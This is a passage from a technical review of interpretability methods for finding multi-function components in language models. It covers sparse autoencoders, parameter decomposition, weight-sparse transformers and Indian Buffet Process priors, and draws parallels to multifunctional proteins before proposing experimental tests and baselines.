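The new method's lead over the SAE is well within the variation between runs. Its clearer advantage is that it uses fewer directions. In a test with 2,000 training patches, it used 19 of the 128 available and the SAE used 61, although it took 44 seconds to train and the SAE took 3. The IBP did worse than the SAE, especially on house numbers. But every experiment fixed the dictionary at 128 directions, so this result is weak evidence of how well the IBP can infer how many are needed. Image patches are also much simpler than a language model's activations.

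### Codes made of zeros and ones

An ordinary SAE can store extra information in the exact strength of a direction. A direction may have a clear meaning when strongly active but respond to unrelated text when weakly active. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) tried to prevent this by allowing only strengths of 0 and 1, which makes the code a token table like the IBP's. They tested this mainly on *transcoders*, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP block's output from its input.

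A language model wrote a description of each direction, then used it to guess where the direction would be active. In SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, these guesses were more accurate on average for binary codes than for ordinary ones. But the binary codes reconstructed the activations less accurately, and their advantage disappeared when directions were weighted by how often they were active. One binary direction was active on more than half of all tokens and had no clear meaning, while no ordinary direction was active on more than a tenth. Quirke and colleagues suggest that information once stored in weak activations had moved into very frequently active directions like this one.

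The one-parameter IBP would be a poor prior for the ordinary codes. With 32 active directions per token, one of the settings in these experiments, it implies that on average about 74 directions are active on more than a tenth of tokens and supply 90 per cent of all the ones. It also implies an average of only about 755 directions in ten billion tokens, while the SAEs that Li and Subramani used have about 16,000 per layer. The second parameter, β, could correct both figures by spreading the ones over more directions.

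Several language systems already use IBP priors, but for other purposes. *Anchor & Transform* (2020) applies one to a table whose rows are vocabulary words and whose columns are shared vectors, in order to store the words compactly. *Variational Bayesian Sequence-to-Sequence Networks for Memory-Efficient Sign Language Translation* (2021) also aims to save memory. *Adaptive Network Sparsification with Dependent Variational Beta-Bernoulli Dropout* (2018) uses the prior to decide which parts of a neural network to switch off. The variational SAEs studied in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) are closer to dictionary learning. They treat each token's code as random but keep the number of active directions fixed. None of these methods infers which functions a language model's units perform.

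### Splitting the weights

*Parameter decomposition* splits the weights that carry out a computation, whereas SAEs split the activations that result from it. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a version that looks for simple components that add up to the original weights, with only a few necessary on any input. Each component was as large as the whole network, which made the method computationally demanding. Later versions divide each weight matrix into *rank-one* parts, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction.

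For example, suppose three neurons read two inputs, a and b. Each cell gives the weight on a and then the weight on b.

| | Original weights | Part for a | Part for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Neuron 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Neuron 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

The two parts add up to the original matrix, and neuron 1 contributes to both. A researcher can remove the part for a and leave neuron 1's response to b intact, whereas ablating the whole neuron would damage its responses to both a and b. The separation is less clean when a and b occur together. If a is 1 and b is −1, neuron 1's total input is 0 and it stays inactive, although the part for a alone would activate it.

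The real parts are unknown, so the method has to learn them. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), a small network estimates the importance g of each part on each input, from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies the part by a random number between g and 1, so a part with g = 1 stays intact, while one with g = 0 may be left unchanged, shrunk or removed. Training keeps the outputs close to those of the original network while pushing g towards zero.

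These rules make feature splitting harder. Suppose a matrix W performs a single function and the method uses one copy of it for half the inputs and another for the rest. Two full copies would add up to 2W instead of W, while two half-strength copies would both be needed on every input. Neither arrangement reduces the number of important parts.

The 2025 paper tested the method on a small network whose 50 neurons approximate 100 functions, one for each input. The method split the first weight matrix into 100 parts, one per function, each using several neurons. It treated the second matrix as a single component, whereas its 2025 predecessor split that matrix into about 100. The same network can therefore appear to have one shared output component or many separate ones, depending on the method. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) disputes a common interpretation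 of this kind of network, but the network's neurons still contribute to several parts in the decomposition.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied an improved version of the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Besides using random multipliers, this version searches for the combination of multipliers that does the most damage. The decomposition contained about 10,000 parts in regular use, of which an average of 205 mattered for each token. When the researchers ran the method with half to four times the usual capacity, it used between 6,500 and 7,000 parts each time, counted slightly differently. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all of the extra directions in a larger dictionary.

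A part can span several attention heads. One pair of parts in the second layer directs attention to recent tokens in several heads, and ablating one of the two greatly reduced that attention. Splitting can therefore also join pieces of different units that together perform one function.

Some trial decompositions contained parts that seemed to have two unrelated functions, one for strongly positive signals and one for strongly negative signals. To discourage this, the method gives a part that is fully important on n tokens a penalty proportional to n × log₂(1 + n). The penalty is 1,530 for one part that serves two functions on 100 tokens each, and 1,332 in total for two separate parts. The IBP does the opposite, giving one popular column a higher probability than two rarer ones.

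The decomposition is still approximate. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the parts that the method labelled important, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12 per cent of its training. A short search for damaging combinations of supposedly unimportant parts found combinations that changed the predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83, and a search 16 times as long raised this to 40. The parts that the method discards can therefore still matter in unusual combinations.

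Parameter decomposition is also limited by scale. Shi and colleagues put its largest demonstrations at about 100 million parameters. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a model with 27 billion parameters, but replaced only one of its matrices at a time. Their method approximates a matrix W as the product AB, where most entries of A and B are zero, so each intermediate unit connects to only a few inputs and outputs. In tests on single matrices, decompositions trained with Bushnaq's original goal did not reproduce the models' behaviour closely enough for Yan and colleagues to compare circuits. Their own method produced circuits with fewer connections than a modified version of that goal did, using less than 1 per cent as much data. However, it rewards few connections and accurate reconstruction, which does not guarantee that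 each intermediate unit has a single function.

### Training models with fewer connections

Another approach is to train a model whose concepts are less entangled to begin with. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

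The researchers then tested 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it while every other unit stayed at its average activation. When a sparse model and an ordinary model had the same general prediction accuracy, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Ablating a circuit also severely damaged performance on its task.

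In the circuit for quotation marks, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The two neurons and the head's two channels have a total of 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Some of the other 32 may serve different behaviours. Gao and colleagues report that some units, especially in harder tasks, still perform other tasks, though much less than in ordinary models. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability.

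In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a single weight can be explained across all of a model's text. They ablated a weight, found the tokens where predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. For example, if removing the weight increases the prediction loss by 0.010, and restoring it only where the rule applies reduces that increase to 0.002, the rule accounts for 80 per cent of the effect. A rule passed if it accounted for at least 75 per cent of the effect, restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25 per cent, and the rule applied to no more than half of the tokens.

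On new text, 15 per cent of the nonzero weights in Gao's model reliably passed the test. In another sparse model, 9.6 per cent passed, compared with 1.5 per cent in an ordinary model of the same design and 0.4 per cent in a small Pythia model. Passing does not establish that a weight has only one function, because a rule such as "after a quotation mark or inside a list" could combine two. A weight may fail because its single function is hard to describe or its effect is too small to measure.

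### Overlap among the parts

After a unit is split, its parts can still belong to several circuits. The two attention parts that handle recent tokens matter on more than 96 per cent of tokens, so they probably support many behaviours. Li and Subramani describe a way to build circuits from 425,984 SAE features, of which between 10,700 and 31,100 receive a nonzero score on a given example. Their method selects features separately for each task, so an SAE feature can also belong to any number of circuits.

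The number of memberships also depends on how finely a method divides the model. Suppose an SAE has a feature for digits that appears in circuits for addition, dates and prices. A larger dictionary might replace it with a separate feature for each use. Each feature would then have one membership instead of three, even though the language model has not changed. Parameter decomposition seems less sensitive to this choice, because the number of parts stayed almost constant as capacity grew. But some of those parts could still have several functions.

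If every part had exactly one function, a partition could group the parts without a prior that allows overlap. A unit whose parts fall in different groups would still belong to each of those groups. In the six-unit example, parts 6a and 6b are in separate groups, but ablating unit 6 removes both. Predicting the damage requires a record that unit 6 contributes to both A and B, which its two ones in Z provide.

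## Can membership counts identify multi-function components?

No published study appears to have fitted an IBP to the components of a trained transformer and then tested the shared components experimentally. The closest work on a language model, by Shilov and colleagues, uses partitions. Biology offers better evidence, because proteins also work in groups and some have several functions.

### IBP priors inside neural networks

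Researchers have trained neural networks with IBP priors. *Hierarchical Indian Buffet Neural Networks for Bayesian Continual Learning* (Kessler, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) uses one in a network that learns a probability distribution over its weights. The prior lets the network grow or shrink as new tasks arrive. *Bayesian Structure Adaptation for Continual Learning* (2019) gives each task a mask of zeros and ones that selects the weights it uses. All tasks draw on the network's nodes in the same order, so later tasks tend to reuse weights from earlier ones.

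Both methods create sharing in a new network instead of finding it in a finished one. The masks also show only which tasks use a weight, and a weight used by two tasks may perform the same computation in both.

### Proteins in several complexes

A protein complex is a group of proteins that bind together to do a job in the cell. *Identifying Protein Complexes in High-Throughput Protein Interaction Screens* (Chu, Ghahramani and colleagues, 2006) used an IBP to infer complexes in yeast and let each protein belong to several. The data came from purifications, in which biologists tagged one protein, pulled it out of the cell and recorded which others came with it. Each purification gives a list of proteins, similar to the list of important neurons for each prompt.

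Chu and colleagues counted how many purifications each pair of proteins shared. If A is the table of these counts, they calculated

K = A + γA² + γ²A³ + …, D_ij = K_ij / √(K_ii K_jj)

The higher powers of A count indirect routes, such as the one between two proteins that never appear together but share a partner. The number γ makes longer routes count less. The model uses D_ij, which lies between 0 and 1, as the probability that proteins i and j belong to the same complex.

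A pair of proteins that shares n complexes contributes a factor of D_ijⁿ to the likelihood, and a pair that shares none contributes 1 − D_ij. If D_ij is 0.9, the factor is 0.1 for no shared complexes, 0.9 for one and 0.81 for two. A second shared complex therefore makes that pair's data less probable, whereas in a noisy-or it makes a link more probable. The model adds a second membership only when doing so helps to explain a protein's ties to other partners.

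The main test used nine purifications and 43 proteins from the RNA polymerases, three enzymes that copy DNA into RNA and have well-known structures. With α = 1, the three largest inferred complexes corresponded to the three polymerases. *The expression of Rpb10, a small subunit common to RNA polymerases* lists seven proteins that belong to more than one polymerase, and six of them were in the data.

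| Protein | Known polymerases | Shared membership reported by Chu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| RPB5 | I, II and III | I, II and III |
| RPB8 | I, II and III | I, II and III |
| RPO26 | I, II and III | I and III |
| RPB10 | I, II and III | none |
| RPC40 | I and III | I and III |
| RPC19 | I and III | none |

The model identified four of the six as shared and gave three of them the right set of polymerases. This is encouraging, but six proteins are too few to estimate an error rate. In a larger test with 191 proteins, the model found 20 complexes, most of which matched earlier results. Chu and colleagues caution that few of the complexes had independent confirmation and that some contaminants inevitably end up in complexes. They did not compare the IBP with another model that allows overlap.

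A component correctly counted as a member of several communities may still have only one function. For example, the protein RPB5 is part of all three RNA polymerases but may do much the same job in each, because the small proteins they share bind or bridge the larger parts that do the copying.

*Genome-Wide Detection and Analysis of Multifunctional Genes* (Pritykin, Ghersi and Singh, 2015) uses the Gene Ontology, a catalogue that separates the biological processes genes take part in, such as DNA repair, from their molecular functions, such as binding a particular molecule. In humans, flies and yeast, only 12 to 35 per cent of genes involved in several distinct processes also had several distinct molecular functions. The true share may be higher, since the catalogue has fewer entries for molecular functions. Still, many of these genes may perform one molecular function in several processes,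 like a neuron that performs one computation in several tasks.

### Predicting multifunctional proteins from overlaps

Some proteins have unrelated functions. Human aconitase is an enzyme that helps release energy from food, but when iron levels change it regulates the production of other proteins. Biologists call these *moonlighting* proteins and have discovered most of them by accident.

In *Extreme multifunctional proteins identified from a human protein interaction network* (2015), Chapple, Robisson and colleagues systematically searched for such proteins in a network of 12,865 proteins and 74,388 interactions. They divided the network into 855 clusters using an algorithm that allows overlap but does not use an IBP. They then gave a cluster a function if at least half of its annotated members had that function in the Gene Ontology.

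About 30 per cent of the proteins (3,846) belonged to several clusters. Chapple and colleagues kept only those in clusters with dissimilar functions, meaning functions that rarely occurred in the same protein and rarely occurred in proteins that interact. This left 430 candidates, about 11 per cent of the proteins in several clusters.

One candidate was ERBB2, a receptor that passes signals into the cell and helps switch on certain genes. The method placed it in two clusters, one for signalling and one for a broad category that includes copying DNA into RNA.

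To see how many candidates could arise by chance, the researchers repeated the search on randomised data.

| Data | Average number of candidates |
|---|---|
| Real network and annotations | 430 |
| Functions shuffled among proteins | 7.6 |
| Links randomised, with the same distribution of links per protein but reassigned among the proteins | 26.8 |
| Links placed completely at random | 0.4 |

The real network therefore contains structure that chance alone does not produce. But these controls do not show that the candidates have unrelated functions, so Chapple and colleagues also checked them against a list of 39 known human moonlighting proteins. Their method found six of them, compared with 1.3 expected by chance. It could not have found another six, because those belonged to clusters without a known function.

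The sensitivity on this list was thus 15 per cent. The precision, the share of candidates that are correct, could be anywhere from 1.4 per cent, if only the six known proteins are correct, to 100 per cent. *Detecting overlapping protein complexes based on a generative model* describes the same difficulty. It has no reference list of true multifunctional proteins, so it compares its shared proteins with those from other methods and from catalogues of complexes. The lists overlap more than they would by chance, but methods can agree because they make the same mistake.

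Other researchers start from known functions or known examples. In *Genome-scale identification and characterization of moonlighting proteins*, Khan, Chen and colleagues (2014) group each protein's catalogue entries to see whether they describe several functions. *A method for identifying moonlighting proteins* trains a classifier on known cases and reports an accuracy above 91 per cent on one data set. Neither approach transfers easily to language models, which have no comparable catalogue of functions and few confirmed multi-function units.

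### When the number of links predicts almost as well

The number of connections a component has is a serious alternative explanation for good results. In Chapple's network, the candidate multi-function proteins had 74.6 interactions on average, compared with 21.9 for other proteins in several clusters. Proteins with many functions may need many partners, but having many partners also gives a protein more chances to fall into several clusters.

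Gillis and Pavlidis (2011), in *The Impact of Multifunctional Genes on "Guilt by Association" Analysis*, showed how misleading this can be. Many methods predict a gene's function from the functions of its partners. Gillis and Pavlidis instead ranked all genes once, by number of links, and used that ranking for every function. In the table, random guessing scores 0.5.

| Data | GeneMANIA, an established method | Number of links only |
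|---|---|---|
| Protein interactions, Gene Ontology functions | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Protein interactions, known pathways | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Genes active together, Gene Ontology functions | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Genes active together, known pathways | 0.63 | 0.56 |

On protein interactions, the simple ranking achieved about two-thirds of GeneMANIA's improvement over guessing, although it ignored which proteins interact. A support vector machine scored 0.60 in the first of these tests, slightly below the ranking's 0.64. *Gene Function Prediction from Functional Association Networks* later used such rankings as standard comparisons for a new method.

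The pattern of a gene's links carries some information beyond their number. Pritykin and colleagues defined multifunctional genes from the catalogue, without using the network, and compared them with other genes that had similar numbers of links. The partners of multifunctional genes were still spread over more clusters. A community model could therefore outperform a count of links, but researchers have to measure by how much.

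### Fitting rival models to the same data

A test for neural networks can begin by listing the important neurons for each of many prompts. The attribution method used to make these lists needs to be checked separately. Arora and colleagues tested theirs on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which scores how closely circuits of different sizes reproduce a model's behaviour. The benchmark uses whole attention heads and MLP blocks, so a good score does not guarantee accurate results for neurons.

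The researchers would then fit four models to the same lists. All four can use the noisy-or model of prompts and neurons described earlier, so that they differ only in the form of membership and its prior.

| Memberships | Number of communities | Score for ranking units |
|---|---|---|
| Partition | inferred | spread of partners across groups |
| Shares | inferred | one minus the largest share |
| Zeros and ones, ordinary prior | fixed, with several values tried | probability of two or more memberships |
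| Zeros and ones, IBP prior | inferred | probability of two or more memberships |

A partition cannot give a unit two memberships, but it can still help to find shared units through the *participation coefficient*, one of the measures that Pritykin and colleagues used:

participation = 1 − Σ_g (fraction of the unit's links that go to group g)²

In the six-unit example, suppose the partition is {1, 2, 3, 6} and {4, 5}. Unit 6 has three links to the first group and two to the second, so its score is 1 − (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.48. Unit 4 has one link to each group and scores higher, at 0.50, although it belongs only to B. An overlapping model should do better here. In larger groups, where most of an ordinary unit's links stay inside its own group, the partition may do just as well.

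Independent component analysis could be another alternative. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* applied it to three language models and treated a neuron's weight in a network as zero if it fell below a threshold. Lowering the threshold can increase a neuron's membership count, so researchers would have to choose it before they see the test results.

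### Counting memberships in the posterior

The probability that a unit has two or more memberships should be calculated as the share of posterior samples in which it does, not by multiplying its separate membership probabilities. If a unit belongs only to community A in half of the samples and only to community B in the other half, multiplying gives 25 per cent, but the correct value is zero.

Near-duplicate communities can also inflate membership counts. *Bayesian Nonparametric Factor Analysis via Marginalized Dirichlet Process Column Clustering* (2026) points out that the beta process has no mechanism for treating two columns as redundant. The IBP prior penalizes a column that almost repeats an existing one no more than any other column of the same size. If two communities have 20 members each and share 19 of them, those 19 units may each gain a second membership without having a second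 function.

As a simple precaution, researchers can merge columns whose members mostly overlap, using a cut-off fixed in advance. They should also ignore communities with a single member. In the model of Chu and colleagues, these communities do not affect the likelihood, so their number comes entirely from the prior. Membership counts still depend on ruling out inverted columns and other tables that predict the same data.

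### Simple baselines

The rankings from the four models need to beat rankings that require no community model:

- the number of tasks for which a unit is among the most important;
- how active the unit is overall, or how many lists it appears on;
- the number of other units it has links to.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) has data suited to the first of these. It selects the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for each of up to 46 tasks in six models and measures how much the selections overlap. If 0.1 per cent of neurons were picked at random for each of 46 tasks, about one neuron in 1,000 would be picked for two or more tasks. A much higher number would show that tasks share neurons, but this could be because many of the tasks are similar. A stronger baseline would count only tasks whose neurons rarely overlap, as Chapple and colleagues counted only dissimilar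 functions.

Researchers should also compare units that appear on similar numbers of lists. If an IBP ranking works only because it puts units that appear on many lists first, its advantage will disappear in these comparisons.

### Networks with known circuits

The first check needs networks where the right answer is known. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides transformers trained to follow specified circuits, including one for naming the person who receives something in a sentence. Training aligns the network's internal computation with the specified circuit and prevents units outside it from affecting the output. A zero in the membership table therefore means that the unit has no role, not just that nobody found an effect.

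A test of membership counts would need a network with two circuits and three kinds of shared unit. One unit could perform the same step for both circuits, another a different step for each, and a third could supply a general signal to the whole network. A useful method would rank the unit with two different steps above the others. A method that gives all three units two memberships detects sharing but not multiple functions.

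Small networks that control agents in simple games are a less artificial test. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) trains such networks to form modules and looks for them with the Louvain algorithm. In one group of networks, two modules continued to share input features, and the standard Louvain algorithm failed to separate the modules in the first layer. An overlapping model could do better there.

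### Disrupting one function and sparing the other

Success on designed networks may not carry over to language models, so the next step is to intervene on the highest-ranked units. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) links attention heads to reasoning functions such as retrieval and mathematics, then masks selected heads to see how performance changes. To test shared units this way, researchers would need to measure both the function they try to disrupt and the one they try to spare.

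Ablating the whole unit can't show whether it performs one computation or two, because the ablation should damage both functions in either case. Cutting only its connections to the other members of A can't show this either. That cut damages A and spares B whether the unit computes two different results or a single result that both A and B use.

Two further interventions are more informative. One removes the inputs that the unit uses in A. The other inserts the unit's activation from a prompt that uses A into a prompt that uses B.

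| Intervention | One computation reused | Two distinct computations |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the unit | damages A and B | damages A and B |
| Cut its connections to other members of A | damages A | damages A |
| Remove the inputs it uses in A | usually damages A and B | damages A |
| Insert its activation from A into B | changes B's answer predictably | does not change B's answer predictably |

The addition neurons in Llama illustrate the last row. If researchers insert activations from 10 + 5 into a question about months, a shared addition mechanism should move the answer towards March, since counting 15 months from January wraps around to the third month. A failed transfer is weaker evidence, because the inserted activation may be unusual in its new context. Researchers should therefore confirm that the same procedure works between two prompts that both use B.

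Researchers should repeat these tests in the opposite direction, disrupting B and sparing A. Otherwise, A may look more vulnerable only because it is a harder task. If other units can replace the one under study, the intervention must include them too.

### The base-rate problem

Most units with a high score may still be false finds if multi-function units are rare. Suppose a model has 1,000 units and 50 of them truly have several functions. A method with 80 per cent sensitivity finds 40 of the 50. If it also wrongly selects 10 per cent of the other 950, it adds 95 false finds. Its precision is

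40 / (40 + 95) = 30%

At the same rates, a search of Llama's 430,080 neurons would correctly flag about 17,000 as multi-function and wrongly flag about 41,000. Precision depends on both the error rate and the true number of multi-function units, as the following cases show for 1,000 units and 80 per cent sensitivity.

| Units with several functions | False positive rate | True finds | False finds | Precision |
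|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 50 | 10% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 40 | 19 | 68% |
| 200 | 10% | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 500 | 10% | 400 | 50 | 89% |

Nobody knows which row describes a language model. *How Language Models Make Analogies* (2026) finds that most neurons in one middle layer contribute to many patterns for topics, languages and abstract story types. The share of neurons with several roles could therefore be far above 5 per cent. But a neuron can contribute to many patterns without performing several distinct computations, so the share that performs several could be much smaller.

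A classifier can have high overall accuracy without finding any moonlighting proteins. If only 39 of Chapple's 12,865 proteins were moonlighting proteins, a classifier that never predicted moonlighting would be 99.7 per cent accurate.

A second test can raise precision considerably. Suppose the interventions confirm 90 per cent of the true finds and wrongly confirm 5 per cent of the false ones. Of the 135 units in the first example, 36 true finds and about 5 false ones would remain, a precision of 88 per cent. This assumes that the two tests' errors are independent, but both tests might wrongly flag a very popular unit, since removing it could damage many behaviours for reasons unrelated to the communities.

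Researchers also need to test some low-scoring units, because testing only the top of a ranking would not reveal multi-function units further down. To distinguish a precision of 30 per cent from one of 20 per cent with the usual statistical standards, they would need to test about 290 units from each ranking, which is manageable. Units that appear in both rankings need testing only once.

### Results that would favour the IBP

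Comparing the two models with memberships of zeros and ones isolates the effect of the prior. Both allow overlap and give posterior probabilities, so any consistent difference comes from the IBP or from how it chooses the number of communities. To make the comparison fair, the number of communities in the model without the IBP should be chosen by how well that model predicts held-out prompts.

| Result | Interpretation |
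|---|---|
| The number of tasks ranks units as well as any model | community models add nothing for this purpose |
| The partition does as well as the overlapping models | modelling overlap directly is unnecessary |
| Shares do as well as zeros and ones | full memberships are unnecessary |
| The ordinary prior does as well as the IBP | the benefit comes from overlap |
| The IBP finds more confirmed units for the same number of tests | the IBP adds something of its own |

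The last result would be convincing only if it held across several language models, values of α and starting points. In networks with known circuits, the IBP should also recover the number of communities at least as well as the search over fixed numbers does.

An IBP prior could give more accurate probabilities than the ordinary prior even if it ranks units no better. If the model assigns each of 100 units a 0.9 probability of being shared, about 90 should pass the interventions. If only 30 pass, the model is badly overconfident. More accurate probabilities would help researchers decide which units to test and when to stop.

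Any advantage from the IBP should be easiest to detect when data are scarce, because a prior matters less as data accumulate. Researchers could fit both models to 1,000, 100,000 and ten million prompts and compare the results at each size. If the IBP helps only with 1,000 prompts, collecting more prompts may be an easier way to get the same improvement.
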